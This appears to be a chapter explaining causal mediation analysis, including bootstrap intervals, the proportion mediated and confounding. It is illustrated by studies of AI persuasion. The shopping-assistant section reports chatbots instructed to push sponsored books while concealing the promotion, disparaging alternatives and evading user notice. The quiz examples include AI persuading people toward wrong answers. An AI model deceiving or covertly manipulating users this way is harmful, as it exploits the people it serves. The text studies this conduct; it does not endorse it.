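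We can use these figures to estimate the hybrid outcome. If the word-count model is right, Claude would have achieved 58.7 + (8.81 − 6.54) = 61.0% compliance had it written only as much as a human does. If the maximizer model is right, Claude would have achieved 66.0% had it used maximizers only as often as a human does. These estimates describe different hypothetical cases because the two models hold different things constant.

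### Wald tests and bootstrap intervals

The oldest common test of an indirect effect is the Sobel test, named after the statistician Michael Sobel. It is a kind of Wald test, meaning that it divides an estimate by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution. The standard error of the product is approximately

SE(ab) = √(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²)

For total words, SE(a) is 12.29 and SE(b) is 0.005. The first term under the root is (622.31 × 0.005)², or about 3.11², and the second is about 0.13², so nearly all the uncertainty comes from b. The formula gives a standard error of about 3.11, close to the 3.14 that Liu and colleagues obtained by resampling. Dividing 6.54 by 3.14 gives 2.08, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.037 and is significant at the 5% level.

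The product of two normally distributed estimates is not normally distributed. Suppose the true values of a and b are both 1, and a sample's estimate of each can be 0.5 too low or too high. If both estimates are too low, their product is 0.25, which is 0.75 below the true value. If both are too high, it is 2.25, which is 1.25 above. A Wald interval extends the same distance in each direction, so it does not reflect this skew, which is worst when a and b are small relative to their standard errors.

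Bootstrapping avoids the assumption of normality. Preacher and Hayes (2008) describe the steps. The researcher draws a new sample of the original size from the participants, with replacement, so one person may appear twice and another not at all. The researcher re-estimates a and b in this sample, multiplies them, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. With 1,000 products sorted from low to high, the 25th and 976th are the ends of a 95% interval.

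The maximizer result shows the skew. A Wald interval would run from 0.53 to 2.53, one point either side of the estimate of 1.53. The bootstrap interval also excludes zero, but it runs from 0.77 to 2.77, which is 0.76 points below the estimate and 1.24 above it.

The effect of total words is significant by the Wald interval (0.39 to 12.69) but not by the bootstrap interval (−0.02 to 12.20). This difference matters little because, with 1,000 resamples, the lower end of the bootstrap interval varies by roughly a quarter of a point between runs, so another run could easily have excluded zero. Both intervals also include effects close to zero and effects larger than Claude's entire advantage.

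Williams and MacKinnon (*Resampling and distribution of the product methods for testing indirect effects*, 2008) simulated models with three mediators and found that bootstrapping generally outperformed the Wald test. Preacher and Hayes recommend a bias-corrected bootstrap interval, although it excluded zero slightly too often in some of Williams and MacKinnon's conditions. No version of the bootstrap interval corrects for a confounded b, because every resample contains the same confounding.

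### Several mediators at once

A parallel mediation model has one equation for each mediator and a single outcome equation containing all of them. With two mediators:

M₁ = i₁ + a₁T + e₁

M₂ = i₂ + a₂T + e₂

Y = j + c′T + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + u

Each product, a₁b₁ or a₂b₂, is a specific indirect effect. Their sum is the total indirect effect, and adding c′ gives the total effect.

The a coefficients mean the same as before, since each is still a difference between two averages, but the meaning of the b coefficients changes. In a single-mediator model of length, b compares longer and shorter texts without holding constant anything else that varies with length. If longer texts also contain more maximizers per 100 words, b includes some of the maximizers' effect. In the parallel model, b₁ compares texts that differ in length but have the same density of maximizers and the same values of every other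 mediator.

Preacher and Hayes therefore warn that a mediator's specific indirect effect differs from the indirect effect estimated when it is the only mediator in the model, unless the mediators are uncorrelated. Adding up the results of separate models can count the same influence twice. The five single-mediator estimates above add up to 7.56 points, while the total indirect effect in the parallel model is 6.20.

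A parallel model also assumes that no mediator causes another. Suppose that writing at length leads a persuader to use more maximizers. Part of the effect of length then passes through maximizers, but the parallel model counts it entirely as an effect of maximizers, because a₂ contains every difference in maximizers between the persuaders, including the part that length produced. The total indirect effect is still correct if the equations are otherwise right, but its division among the mediators changes.

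Liu and colleagues estimated the parallel model with all five mediators:

| Path | Effect, in percentage points | Standard error | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 4.84 | 3.14 | 61% |
| Maximizers | 1.41 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Boosters | 0.30 | 0.43 | 4% |
| Hedges | −0.18 | 0.42 | −2% |
| Emotional tone | −0.18 | 0.17 | −2% |
| All indirect paths | 6.20 | 3.25 | 78% |
| Direct effect | 1.73 | 3.57 | 22% |

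The total effect here is 6.20 + 1.73 = 7.93 points, down from 8.81. Liu and colleagues explain that nine of the 697 quiz takers had no score for emotional tone, so they were excluded from any model that used it. Removing nine people can shift the total by 0.88 points only if they were unusual. If all nine had human persuaders, their average compliance must have been around 26%.

The estimate for length fell from 6.54 in the single-mediator model to 4.84 when the other mediators were added, but the larger model also left out the nine quiz takers with missing tone scores. If those scores were missing because the persuaders wrote little or nothing, these nine cases combined very short texts with very low compliance. Removing them would have lowered the estimate for length even without the other mediators.

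### Why the only significant path need not be the main one

In the parallel model, only the path through maximizers was statistically significant. This result is the basis for Liu and colleagues' suggestion about Claude's extremely confident claims. Because word count was no longer significant, they also infer that length alone is insufficient.

Maximizers account for only 18% of the estimated total effect of 7.93 points, while length accounts for 61%. Even the top of the bootstrap interval for maximizers, 2.69 points, is about a third of the total. If the model is right, most of Claude's advantage came from something other than maximizers.

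Significance depends on the ratio of an estimate to its standard error. This ratio is 1.41/0.50, or 2.8, for maximizers and 4.84/3.14, or 1.5, for length. The path through length is more than three times as large, but its standard error is about six times as large, so only the path through maximizers is significant. Significance means that we can rule out an effect of zero, and it doesn't rank the paths by size.

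The uncertainty arises because Claude and the humans barely overlapped in how much they wrote. The average gap was 622 words, while the standard error of *a* implies that persuaders typically differed from their own group's average by about 160 words. The regression estimates the effect of length from these smaller differences and extrapolates it to a gap almost four times as large, so any error in *b* is multiplied by 622.

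The loss of significance is also a weak reason to dismiss length. Length's estimate fell by 1.70, about half its standard error, which was 3.14 in both models. This small change in the evidence raised the p-value from 0.037 to 0.123.

To find out whether one path is larger than another, a researcher has to test the difference between them. Preacher and Hayes give an example from a study of 141 new employees, in which helpful colleagues increased job satisfaction. The indirect effect through good working relationships was 0.080 and significant, while the effect through understanding office politics was 0.022 and not significant. The difference was 0.057, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.127. Because the interval includes zero, they could not conclude that the effect through relationships was larger.

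The same calculation for the quiz gives a difference of 4.84 − 1.41 = 3.43 points in favour of length. If the errors in the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 and the interval runs from −2.8 to 9.7. This interval includes zero, so we can't tell from this experiment which path is larger.

The five-mediator model can't establish full mediation. The direct effect was no longer significant once the mediators were included, but its standard error of 3.57 gives an interval from about −5.3 to 8.7, which includes both zero and the entire total effect. The total indirect effect also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so it remains unclear how much of Claude's advantage the measured features explain.

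Liu and colleagues also caution that they did not preregister the mediation analyses, that their measures count words without regard to context, and that maximizers may be a proxy for other, unmeasured features of Claude's writing.

An example conversation about which country lies southeast of Australia supports this last caution. Claude wrote "definitely" three times in it. Liu and colleagues mention "definitely" as a maximizer in their discussion, but it isn't among the eight words they counted. So Claude's confidence may be much more pervasive than the maximizer count suggests, and "totally" and "completely" may be a rough sign of it. The booster list has the opposite problem because it includes "so", "right", "too" and "well", which often have nothing to do with emphasis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the list unreliable.

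### When treatment and mediator interact

The equations so far give the mediator the same effect whoever the persuader is. A researcher can relax this by adding a product term:

Y = j + c′T + bM + dTM + u

One more unit of the mediator now raises the outcome by b when the persuader is human and by b + d when it is Claude. The indirect effect is no longer a single number:

- natural indirect effect with Claude as the persuader = a(b + d)
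- indirect effect as Pearl defines it, with a human persuader = ab
- natural direct effect = c′ + di
- controlled direct effect at m = c′ + dm

The earlier invented example fits these formulas if a human uses one maximizer on average (i = 1), Claude uses two more (a = 2), and b = 0.5, c′ = 4 and d = 1. The natural direct effect is 4 + 1 = 5 points. The indirect effect is 2 × 1.5 = 3 points if we start from Claude and 2 × 0.5 = 1 point if we start from the human. The difference between the two indirect effects, ad = 2 points, is the joint part.

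If a researcher leaves out the product term when d is not zero, the regression returns a weighted average of the two slopes, with more weight on the group in which the mediator varies more. This could matter for maximizers in the quiz. The human persuaders wrote so little that a single "totally" greatly increased their maximizer density, so the published slope may mostly describe how quiz takers responded to maximizers from humans. Applying that slope to Claude assumes that quiz takers respond to Claude's maximizers in the same way.

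There is some reason to doubt this. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. With Claude as the persuader, compliance was 60.5% after such an experience and 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the figures were 59.1% and 60.0%. People seem to have held Claude's errors against it more than they did a human's, which may have made its confident language less persuasive.

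A path can also depend on a variable other than the treatment. Hayes and Preacher (2013) discuss the conditional indirect effect, which is the indirect effect at a particular value of such a variable. In the quiz, the obvious variable to use is whether the persuader argued for the right answer. Claude's advantage was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. A model could include a separate b for each case, which would give an indirect effect for each. The published models average over the two cases, so a feature that helps only with deception would look only moderately important.

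### When the outcome is yes or no

Averaging ten answers gives each quiz taker a percentage, for which a linear equation is reasonable. If each answer were analysed separately, the outcome would be yes or no, and the researcher would probably use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of compliance. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of not complying.

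Preacher and Hayes note that the total effect then no longer equals c′ + ab. To see why, suppose that Claude and the human persuaders each use a vivid example in half of their conversations. The humans get compliance 20% of the time without an example and 80% with one, which averages 50%. Claude's log-odds of compliance are exactly 1 higher in both cases, so its rates are about 40% and 92%, which average 66%.

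When the regression includes examples, Claude's coefficient is 1. Without them it is 0.66, the difference in log-odds between 66% and 50%. Claude used no more examples than the humans did, so a is zero and the indirect effect is zero, yet subtracting the coefficients gives 0.66 − 1 = −0.34. The coefficient changed only because logistic regression measures effects on a nonlinear scale, where averaging over different kinds of conversation brings the coefficient closer to zero.

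The definitions based on potential outcomes still apply. The researcher uses the mediator equation to predict the values the mediator would take with a human persuader, puts those values into the outcome equation with T set to 1, and averages the predicted probabilities. This gives E[Y(1,M(0))] in percentage points, and the natural direct and indirect effects follow from it as before.

The choice of scale can also determine whether an interaction appears. An increase of 0.4 in the log-odds raises compliance from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only 93%. In percentage points, Claude's advantage in the quiz was three times as large for deception as for truthful persuasion. Liu and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on individual answers, leaving out questions that more than 90% of unassisted quiz takers got right. In that regression, Claude's advantage was almost the same for deception (0.49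 in log-odds) as for truthful persuasion (0.43). Much of the apparent difference probably arose because people already agreed with truthful persuaders most of the time.

### Suppression and the DeepSeek comparison

Suppression occurs when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and partly or wholly cancel. An AI persuader might gain 5 points from writing more and lose 5 because readers find it irritating. The total effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at that would miss both effects. Two mediators can cancel in the same way. This is why many methodologists have dropped Baron and Kenny's requirement to first establish that the treatment affects the outcome.

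Liu and colleagues report a possible case from a follow-up study, in which 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so they compared these people with the group that had human persuaders in the first study, using only the two question types common to both studies. The total effect of DeepSeek was −0.75 points and not significant. In the parallel model, the indirect effect was +3.24 and the direct effect was −4.58. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's wording made it more persuasive than humans, but something else about it more than offset that gain.

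An indirect effect without a significant total effect is not in itself evidence of suppression. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* describes simulations by Rucker and colleagues in which this pattern occurred nearly half the time at sample sizes typical of psychology. If a and b are both 0.4 in standardised units and there is no direct effect, the total effect is their product, only 0.16, so a study can be large enough to detect each link but too small to detect the total effect.

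The opposite signs in the DeepSeek comparison could also come from differences between the participants in the two studies. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the studies, so they describe this analysis as exploratory. If the people in the second study were harder to persuade, the difference would appear in the regression as a negative direct effect of DeepSeek.

Overestimating the indirect effect could also make the direct effect negative. The direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect, so overestimating the indirect effect by 4 points lowers the direct effect by 4 points. This could happen if extra words make a 15-word message much more persuasive but a 60-word message only slightly more so. A straight line fitted mostly to short messages would then overestimate how much length adds to the persuasiveness of DeepSeek's messages, and the estimated direct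 effect would be negative as a result.

The published parts also don't add up to the total effect of −0.75, since 3.24 − 4.58 = −1.34. The most likely reason is missing data, as in the first study. The human group is the same, and the parallel model includes emotional tone, so it would again exclude quiz takers without a tone score. Excluding them lowered the total by 0.88 points in the comparison with Claude, and here the total is 0.59 points lower. If this explanation is right, −1.34 is the total effect among the people in the parallel model and −0.75 is the total effect in the full sample.

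There is a larger discrepancy between the total effect of −0.75 and the averages that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere. On the two shared types of question, average compliance was 62.55% with DeepSeek and 59.34% with humans, so a regression on the treatment alone should give a total effect of +3.21 points. A few missing participants could not account for the discrepancy, so the mediation model must have used different scores or a different selection of answers. If +3.21 is the right total and the indirect effect is still 3.24, the direct effect is approximately zero and there is no suppression.

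## The proportion mediated

The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It converts a coefficient in awkward units into a plain statement, such as "length explains 60% of the AI's advantage". According to *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, researchers report it more often than any other effect size for mediation models.

The name suggests a number between 0% and 100%, but the formula doesn't guarantee one. Suppose that an AI persuader gains 3 percentage points of compliance over a human because it writes more. The proportion then depends on what the rest of its behaviour does:

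| Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 300% |
| 3 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | undefined |
| 3 | −3.1 | −0.1 | −3,000% |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | −150% |

The path through length is equally strong in every row, yet a change of only 0.2 points in the direct effect moves the proportion from 3,000% to −3,000%. A proportion of 300% means that length alone would have produced three times the observed effect, and that something else cancelled two thirds of that larger effect. This is useful to know, but a proportion like this can't be read as the share of the effect that length explains.

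### Sampling error in a ratio

If the confidence interval for the total effect includes zero, the proportion mediated could be almost anything. This can happen even when the indirect and direct effects are both significant. If the indirect effect is estimated at 4 points and the direct effect at −3, each with a standard error of 1, the proportion is 400%. But a direct effect of −3.9 is also compatible with the data and would give 4,000%, while one of −4.1 would give −4,000%.

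The ratio is much more stable when the direct and indirect effects clearly have the same sign. With a direct effect of +3 and independent errors, the proportion is 57% and its interval runs from about 37% to 77%.

*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of both situations, with 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each. When the direct effect was 0.40 and the indirect effect was 0.20, the true ratio was 0.33 and the estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.56. When the indirect effect was −0.38 instead, the total effect was only 0.02 and the true ratio was −19. The estimates ranged from −13,786 to 24,333, with a median of −4.4, and more than a quarter had the wrong sign.

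Published studies contain milder versions of this. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* (2026) reports that 38.1% of an effect on a liver enzyme passed through a dietary score, with an interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. Dividing the reported indirect effect (−0.0033) by the total effect (−0.0019) gives 174%. The researchers calculated a ratio for each of many simulated draws and then summarised the ratios, which can give a very different result from dividing the two summary figures when the total effect is close to zero.

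A very wide interval can also indicate an error. *Association between life's crucial 9 and sarcopenia* (2025), a study of heart health and muscle loss, reports a proportion of 48.5% with an interval from −429% to 776%. The direct and indirect effects were both negative with p < 0.001, but the total effect was not significant. These results can't all come from the same estimates. The standard error of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard errors, so if the direct and indirect effects are both more than three standard errors below zero, the total effect must be too.

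Most studies that report a proportion mediated give no interval for it. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that 18 of 50 mediation studies reported the proportion, and only two of those 18 gave any measure of its precision.

### When to report it

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021) advises against reporting the proportion mediated when the sample is smaller than 500, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, or when the effects are too small to matter in practice. If an AI persuader's total advantage is 0.1 points, the finding that hedging mediates 90% of it matters little. In all three cases, the review recommends reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead.

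The threshold of 500 is only a rough guide. When Sium and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome with a total effect close to zero, samples of 5,000 still gave estimates as extreme as −107,148. The number of standard errors between the total effect and zero matters more than the sample size. The R package *manymome* enforces the rule about signs by calculating the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

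Ignoring the signs is especially risky when researchers rank things by the proportion mediated. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) studied how to find out which step of an AI agent's work caused its decision. The preregistered plan was to rank steps by the share of their effect that passed through later steps. Mahale then noticed that a step with a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40 has a share of 4/3, so it would rank above a step that acts entirely through later steps, which has a share of exactly 1. A document search might have such opposing effects if it directly supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Mahale now excludes steps whose direct and mediated effects have opposite signs and reports how many there were. Capping the share at 1 would have made them look the same as steps that act entirely through later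 steps.

Sium and colleagues propose two other measures that always lie between 0 and 1:

- mediated magnitude share = |indirect| / (|direct| + |indirect|)
- degree of suppression = 1 − |total| / (|direct| + |indirect|)

One example is a programme that made high-school football players less inclined to use steroids. Its total effect was −0.139, but it also gave players more reasons to use steroids, and this path had an opposing effect of +0.042. The proportion mediated is therefore −30%. The magnitude share is 19%, and the degree of suppression is 38%, meaning that the two paths cancel 38% of their combined size. The magnitude share and degree of suppression don't show the signs of the effects, so readers still need the effects themselves. Both measures also depend on how the researcher divides up the paths, because splitting one path into two opposing ones raises the degree of suppression.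 When all the effects have the same sign, the magnitude share equals the proportion mediated.

The DeepSeek comparison in the quiz study shows how much the proportion mediated can depend on its denominator, the total effect. The indirect effect was +3.24 points, and the published figures imply three different total effects. The proportion mediated is −242% with a total of −1.34, −432% with −0.75 and 101% with +3.21.

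### An AI shopping assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b.

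| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The mediation analysis covers only the 1,207 people in the three persuasion conditions. Its main result concerns the 20.5-point drop in persuasion, from 61.2% to 40.7%, when the model also had to avoid detection. It does not divide up the whole effect of persuasion, because it doesn't address why even the subtle chatbot beat the neutral one by about 14 points. A strategy that was equally common under both instructions would account for none of the 20.5-point drop, even if it caused most of the persuasion.

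Both prompts told the model never to reveal that it was promoting anything, so the gap is not the difference between open and concealed persuasion. The subtle prompt only added that users shouldn't notice. The two groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026, and people were randomly assigned to conditions only within each study. Recruitment was the same both times, so this probably matters little.

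The researchers identified eleven persuasive strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models labelled every book description, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. The mediator is the difference, within each conversation, between how often the chatbot used the strategy in favour of sponsored books and how often it used it in favour of the others.

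Three strategies predicted the choice of a sponsored book:

| Strategy | Difference under plain persuasion | Difference under subtle persuasion | Coefficient, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active hedging (caveats and warnings about the other books) | 55 | 38 | 20.9 |
| Understated description (flat, minimal text for the other books) | 42 | 8 | 18.9 |
| Personalization (linking the sponsored book to the user's tastes) | 65 | 33 | 11.8 |

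The coefficient is the change in the chance of choosing a sponsored book when the difference goes from 0 to 100 percentage points. Understated description accounts for more of the gap than active hedging, which Salvi and colleagues call the strongest predictor. Multiplying each coefficient by the change between the two conditions gives about 6.4 points for understated description, 3.8 for personalization and 3.6 for active hedging. The subtle instruction reduced understated description twice as much as active hedging, which is why its path is larger. These three paths add up to 13.8 points, while the total for all eleven strategies is 11.8, so the other eight together contribute about −2.

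A regression coefficient can miss an important strategy, as may have happened with lavish praise. Under plain persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, yet this strategy had no significant coefficient. Salvi and colleagues suggest that it varied too little within conditions for the regression to detect an association. The coefficients are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for the broader conclusion that disparaging the alternatives matters more than praising the sponsored book.

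### Why the shares don't add up

Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with LIWC measures of each description: word count, analytical thinking, confidence, emotional tone, allure and certainty. The main text reports seven measures and a mediated proportion of 74%, but the supplementary tables list six measures and report 78%. The printed effects imply 75%. Salvi and colleagues then put both sets of mediators into one model.

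| Mediators | Part of the 20.5-point gap | Share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven strategies | 11.8 | 57% | 26% to 103% |
| Six LIWC measures | 15.4 | 75% | 35% to 137% |
| All seventeen | 18.9 | 92% | 48% to 163% |

Adding 57% and 75% would give 132%, but this sum includes some of the same influence twice, because a description that contains almost no information about a book is labelled understated and also has a low word count. The separate models in the quiz experiment have the same problem.

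We can calculate the overlap from the table. Adding the strategies to the LIWC measures raises the explained part by 3.5 points, from 15.4 to 18.9. Adding the LIWC measures to the strategies raises it by 7.1 points. The remaining 8.3 points, about 40% of the whole gap, are the overlap, and they are credited to whichever set enters the model first. We therefore can't tell from the data whether shoppers responded to the number of words or to the lack of enthusiasm that went with it.

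The combined model has the same problem. The coefficient for active hedging falls from 20.9 to 14.2, and none of the seventeen mediators is significant after correction for multiple tests. The features account for over 90% of the gap as a group, but these results don't establish that any particular one contributes.

The 92% estimate is also imprecise. After adjusting for all seventeen features, the remaining gap is 1.7 points in the main text (p = 0.76) and 1.5 points in the table, where its interval extends to 12.7. The data are therefore compatible with the features leaving more than half of the original gap unexplained.

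Salvi and colleagues describe the coefficients as "partial associations rather than causal effects" because the models chose their strategies in response to each conversation. For example, a shopper who was easy to persuade may have led the chatbot to personalize more. They are less cautious in the discussion section, where they treat the analysis as confirming that the changes in the chatbots' behaviour account for most of the gap.

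### The "Sponsored" label

The same method gives a much less informative result for the "Sponsored" label. The warning and labels lowered the rate from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop of 5.7 points that was not significant. The indirect effect through the eleven strategies was 0.6 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −4.4 to 5.6.

Salvi and colleagues take the near-zero estimate as confirmation that the label did not change how the models behaved. The interval for the indirect effect is too wide to confirm this, since it extends about as far in each direction as the size of the drop. The better evidence is that the strategies were almost equally common with and without the label.

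The proportion mediated is useless here because the total effect could easily be zero. The proportion's 95% interval is almost 600 percentage points wide. For the LIWC measures, the table gives a share of −57%, with a minus sign that it prints on all such shares. Even without the sign, this doesn't match the printed effects of 0.9 and 5.7 points, whose ratio is only 16%.

An indirect effect near zero also doesn't mean that the label had no effect. A label might make shoppers suspicious without changing what the chatbot writes. The analysis would count this as a direct effect, because all of its mediators are features of the chatbot's text.

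### AI writing on LinkedIn

A high proportion can be statistically precise and still hard to interpret. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, collected 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words. They scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, a language model trained to estimate how heavily AI has edited a text. They measured engagement as the number of reactions and comments, on a logarithmic scale.

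Their main analysis compares 559,149 posts with other posts by the same author, which removes stable differences between authors. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's average received about 1.5% more engagement. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of this association:

| Features | Share of the association with engagement |
|---|---|
| Length | 59.9% |
| Links | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | 4.8% |
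| Bulleted lines, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% |
| Positive sentiment | −3.1% |

Posts with higher AI scores were longer, and longer posts received more engagement, so the path through length is positive. The path through links is also positive, because posts with higher scores contained fewer links and posts with links received less engagement. The negative shares come from features such as bulleted lines, which were more common in posts with higher scores but were associated with less engagement.

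The total association is 0.152 with a standard error of 0.013, so the denominator is far from zero. The direct association is 0.012 with a similar standard error, which puts the proportion between about 80% and 110%. This estimate is far more precise than any in the shopping experiment.

But the share for each feature still depends on what else is in the model. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for length alone, the association fell from 0.152 to 0.090, or by 41%. With all ten features in the model, length's share is 59.9%. Longer posts probably also have more of the features that go with less engagement, such as bulleted lines, and holding these constant makes length look more valuable. Links alone account for 36%, and length and links together for 78%, which is close to the sum of their separate shares. This suggests that length and links overlap much less than the two sets of features in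 the shopping experiment.

The proportion also depends on which posts are compared. Wu and colleagues fitted the same ten features across all authors, using 872,469 posts. The AI score then had a total association of +0.085 with engagement and a direct association of −0.24, which makes the proportion mediated about 380%. For reactions alone, the total was −0.057 and the direct association −0.30, which gives about −430%. The indirect associations are similar, at roughly 0.33 and 0.24, but the totals have opposite signs. A larger sample would not fix this, because the ratio is not a share of the total when the direct and indirect associations have opposite signs.

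### What "explained" means

Wu and colleagues state that their work is correlational, and LinkedIn users were not randomly assigned to write with AI. People who care more about a particular post may both use AI to polish it and make it longer. The engagement could then come from the effort or from the subject.

The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone used AI. Their treatment was a score that EditLens calculated from the text. The ten features come from the same text, so the score may partly depend on them. Suppose a faulty detector scored posts only by length, giving longer posts higher scores. If longer posts received more engagement, the score would predict engagement, and length would "mediate" 100% of the association even if nobody had used AI.

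EditLens is much better than this, but it still gives substantial scores to human writing. LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT's release had an average score of 0.390, compared with 0.504 for the recent posts, and EditLens put 6.6% of the older posts in its highest category. Some of the variation among one author's posts must therefore reflect ordinary differences in style. To that extent, the 92.4% shows that the features associated with a high score also predict engagement, so it reflects how EditLens scores posts as much as it reflects AI writing.

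The order of events is also unclear for links. Someone who wants to share an article starts with the link and may add a few sentences of their own. Someone who wants to publish a short essay may ask an AI to draft it and have no link to include. In both cases, the decision about the link comes first and affects whether the person uses AI, so the link would be a cause of the treatment rather than a mediator.

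The shopping experiment has a much stronger design, because the researchers chose the instructions and the chatbots' text followed from them. Yet both studies report that the measured features account for more than 90% of a difference. The percentage can be calculated in the same way whether or not the treatment was randomized, and whatever the true direction of causation.

Even randomizing the instructions perfectly would not show that changing the features would close the gap. Suppose shoppers respond only to a chatbot's enthusiasm, and the subtle instruction reduces enthusiasm enough to lower the rate by 20 points. Enthusiastic descriptions tend to be longer, but length itself has no effect. Length is a noisy measurement of enthusiasm, so the formula for random error in a mediator applies. If 80% of the variation in length within each condition reflects enthusiasm, a regression will attribute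 16 of the 20 points to length, giving a proportion mediated of 80%.

A regulator who saw that figure might limit how much a chatbot can write about a sponsored book. In this example, the limit would achieve nothing as long as the chatbot stayed equally enthusiastic in fewer words. In the real experiment, word count accounts for 11.4 of the 20.5 points, because descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than the others under plain persuasion and 29 words longer under subtle persuasion. Word count therefore closely tracks the difference between the two conditions. To learn whether cutting 38 words would reduce sales of sponsored books, someone would have to cut them and leave the rest of the pitch unchanged.

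## Unmeasured causes of both the wording and the outcome

A regression gives the right indirect effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both the wording and the outcome. In the quiz experiment, a quiz taker who was unsure might have asked Claude more questions, making it write more, and might also have been more willing to accept its answer. Compliance would then have been higher in longer chats even if length had no effect on it. A variable that affects two others in the analysis, as uncertainty would here, is called a confounder.

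### The assumptions

Let C stand for everything the researchers measured about participants before the experiment, such as age or prior knowledge, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of". A mediation analysis usually rests on four assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounder of treatment and outcome:** Y(t,m) ⊥ T given C. This fails if people choose their own persuader and trusting people prefer Claude.
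- **No unmeasured confounder of treatment and mediator:** M(t) ⊥ T given C. This fails if talkative people prefer Claude and also draw longer messages out of any persuader.
- **No unmeasured confounder of mediator and outcome:** Y(t,m) ⊥ M given T = t and C. This fails in the case of the unsure quiz taker.
- **No confounder of mediator and outcome that the treatment changes:** Y(t,m) ⊥ M(t′) given C, where t and t′ can be different treatments. This fails if Claude makes people more engaged in the chat than a human does, and engaged people both receive longer messages and comply more.

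Imai and colleagues express these conditions in two steps, which they call sequential ignorability. Given C, the treatment must be as good as random. Given C and the treatment, the mediator must then be as good as random too:

- {Y(t′,m), M(t)} ⊥ T given C
- Y(t′,m) ⊥ M(t) given T = t and C

The analysis also needs overlap, meaning that any value of the mediator that occurs under one treatment can also occur under the other. The quiz experiment comes close to violating this for length, because Claude hardly ever wrote as little as a typical human.

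### The mediation formula

The assumptions allow researchers to calculate the unobservable hybrid outcome, Y(1,M(0)), from ordinary data. To keep the notation short, suppose there are no covariates C. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Split people up by the mediator value they would have with a human persuader: E[Y(1,M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1,m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m). This is true by definition.
2. Drop the condition M(0) = m, which the fourth assumption allows: Σₘ E[Y(1,m)] × P(M(0) = m).
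3. Replace both terms with averages from the data, which the other three assumptions allow: Σₘ E[Y | T=1, m] × P(m | T=0).

The same steps for Y(1,M(1)) give Σₘ E[Y | T=1, m] × P(m | T=1). Subtracting one from the other gives the mediation formula:

natural indirect effect = Σₘ E[Y | T=1, m] × (P(m | T=1) − P(m | T=0))

When there are covariates, the researcher applies the formula within each group of similar people and averages the results. If the outcome changes linearly with the mediator, the formula reduces to the usual product ab.

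Suppose that Claude uses a maximizer in 50% of its chats and humans in 20% of theirs. People comply with Claude 74% of the time when its chat contains a maximizer and 62% when it doesn't, so they comply 68% of the time overall. They comply with humans 60% of the time. The formula gives an indirect effect of 74 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 62 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 3.6 percentage points. The total effect is 8 points, so the direct effect is 4.4.

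A confounder can produce the same data even when maximizers have no effect on compliance. Suppose half of the quiz takers are unsure and comply with Claude 80% of the time, while the others comply 56% of the time. If Claude uses maximizers in 75% of its chats with unsure people and 25% of its chats with the others, compliance is again 74% in chats with a maximizer and 62% in chats without one. The formula still gives an indirect effect of 3.6 points, but the true effect is zero.

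### Why randomizing the model does not randomize the wording

Random assignment of the persuader guarantees the first two assumptions, because neither trusting nor talkative people can choose Claude. It doesn't guarantee the third, because people assigned to Claude who read many maximizers may differ in other ways from those who read few, as they did in the example. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) stresses that no randomization can enforce the second half of sequential ignorability. Randomizing the wording as well as the persuader would remove the confounding, but the experiment would no longer show how the persuader affects the wording, as Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*.

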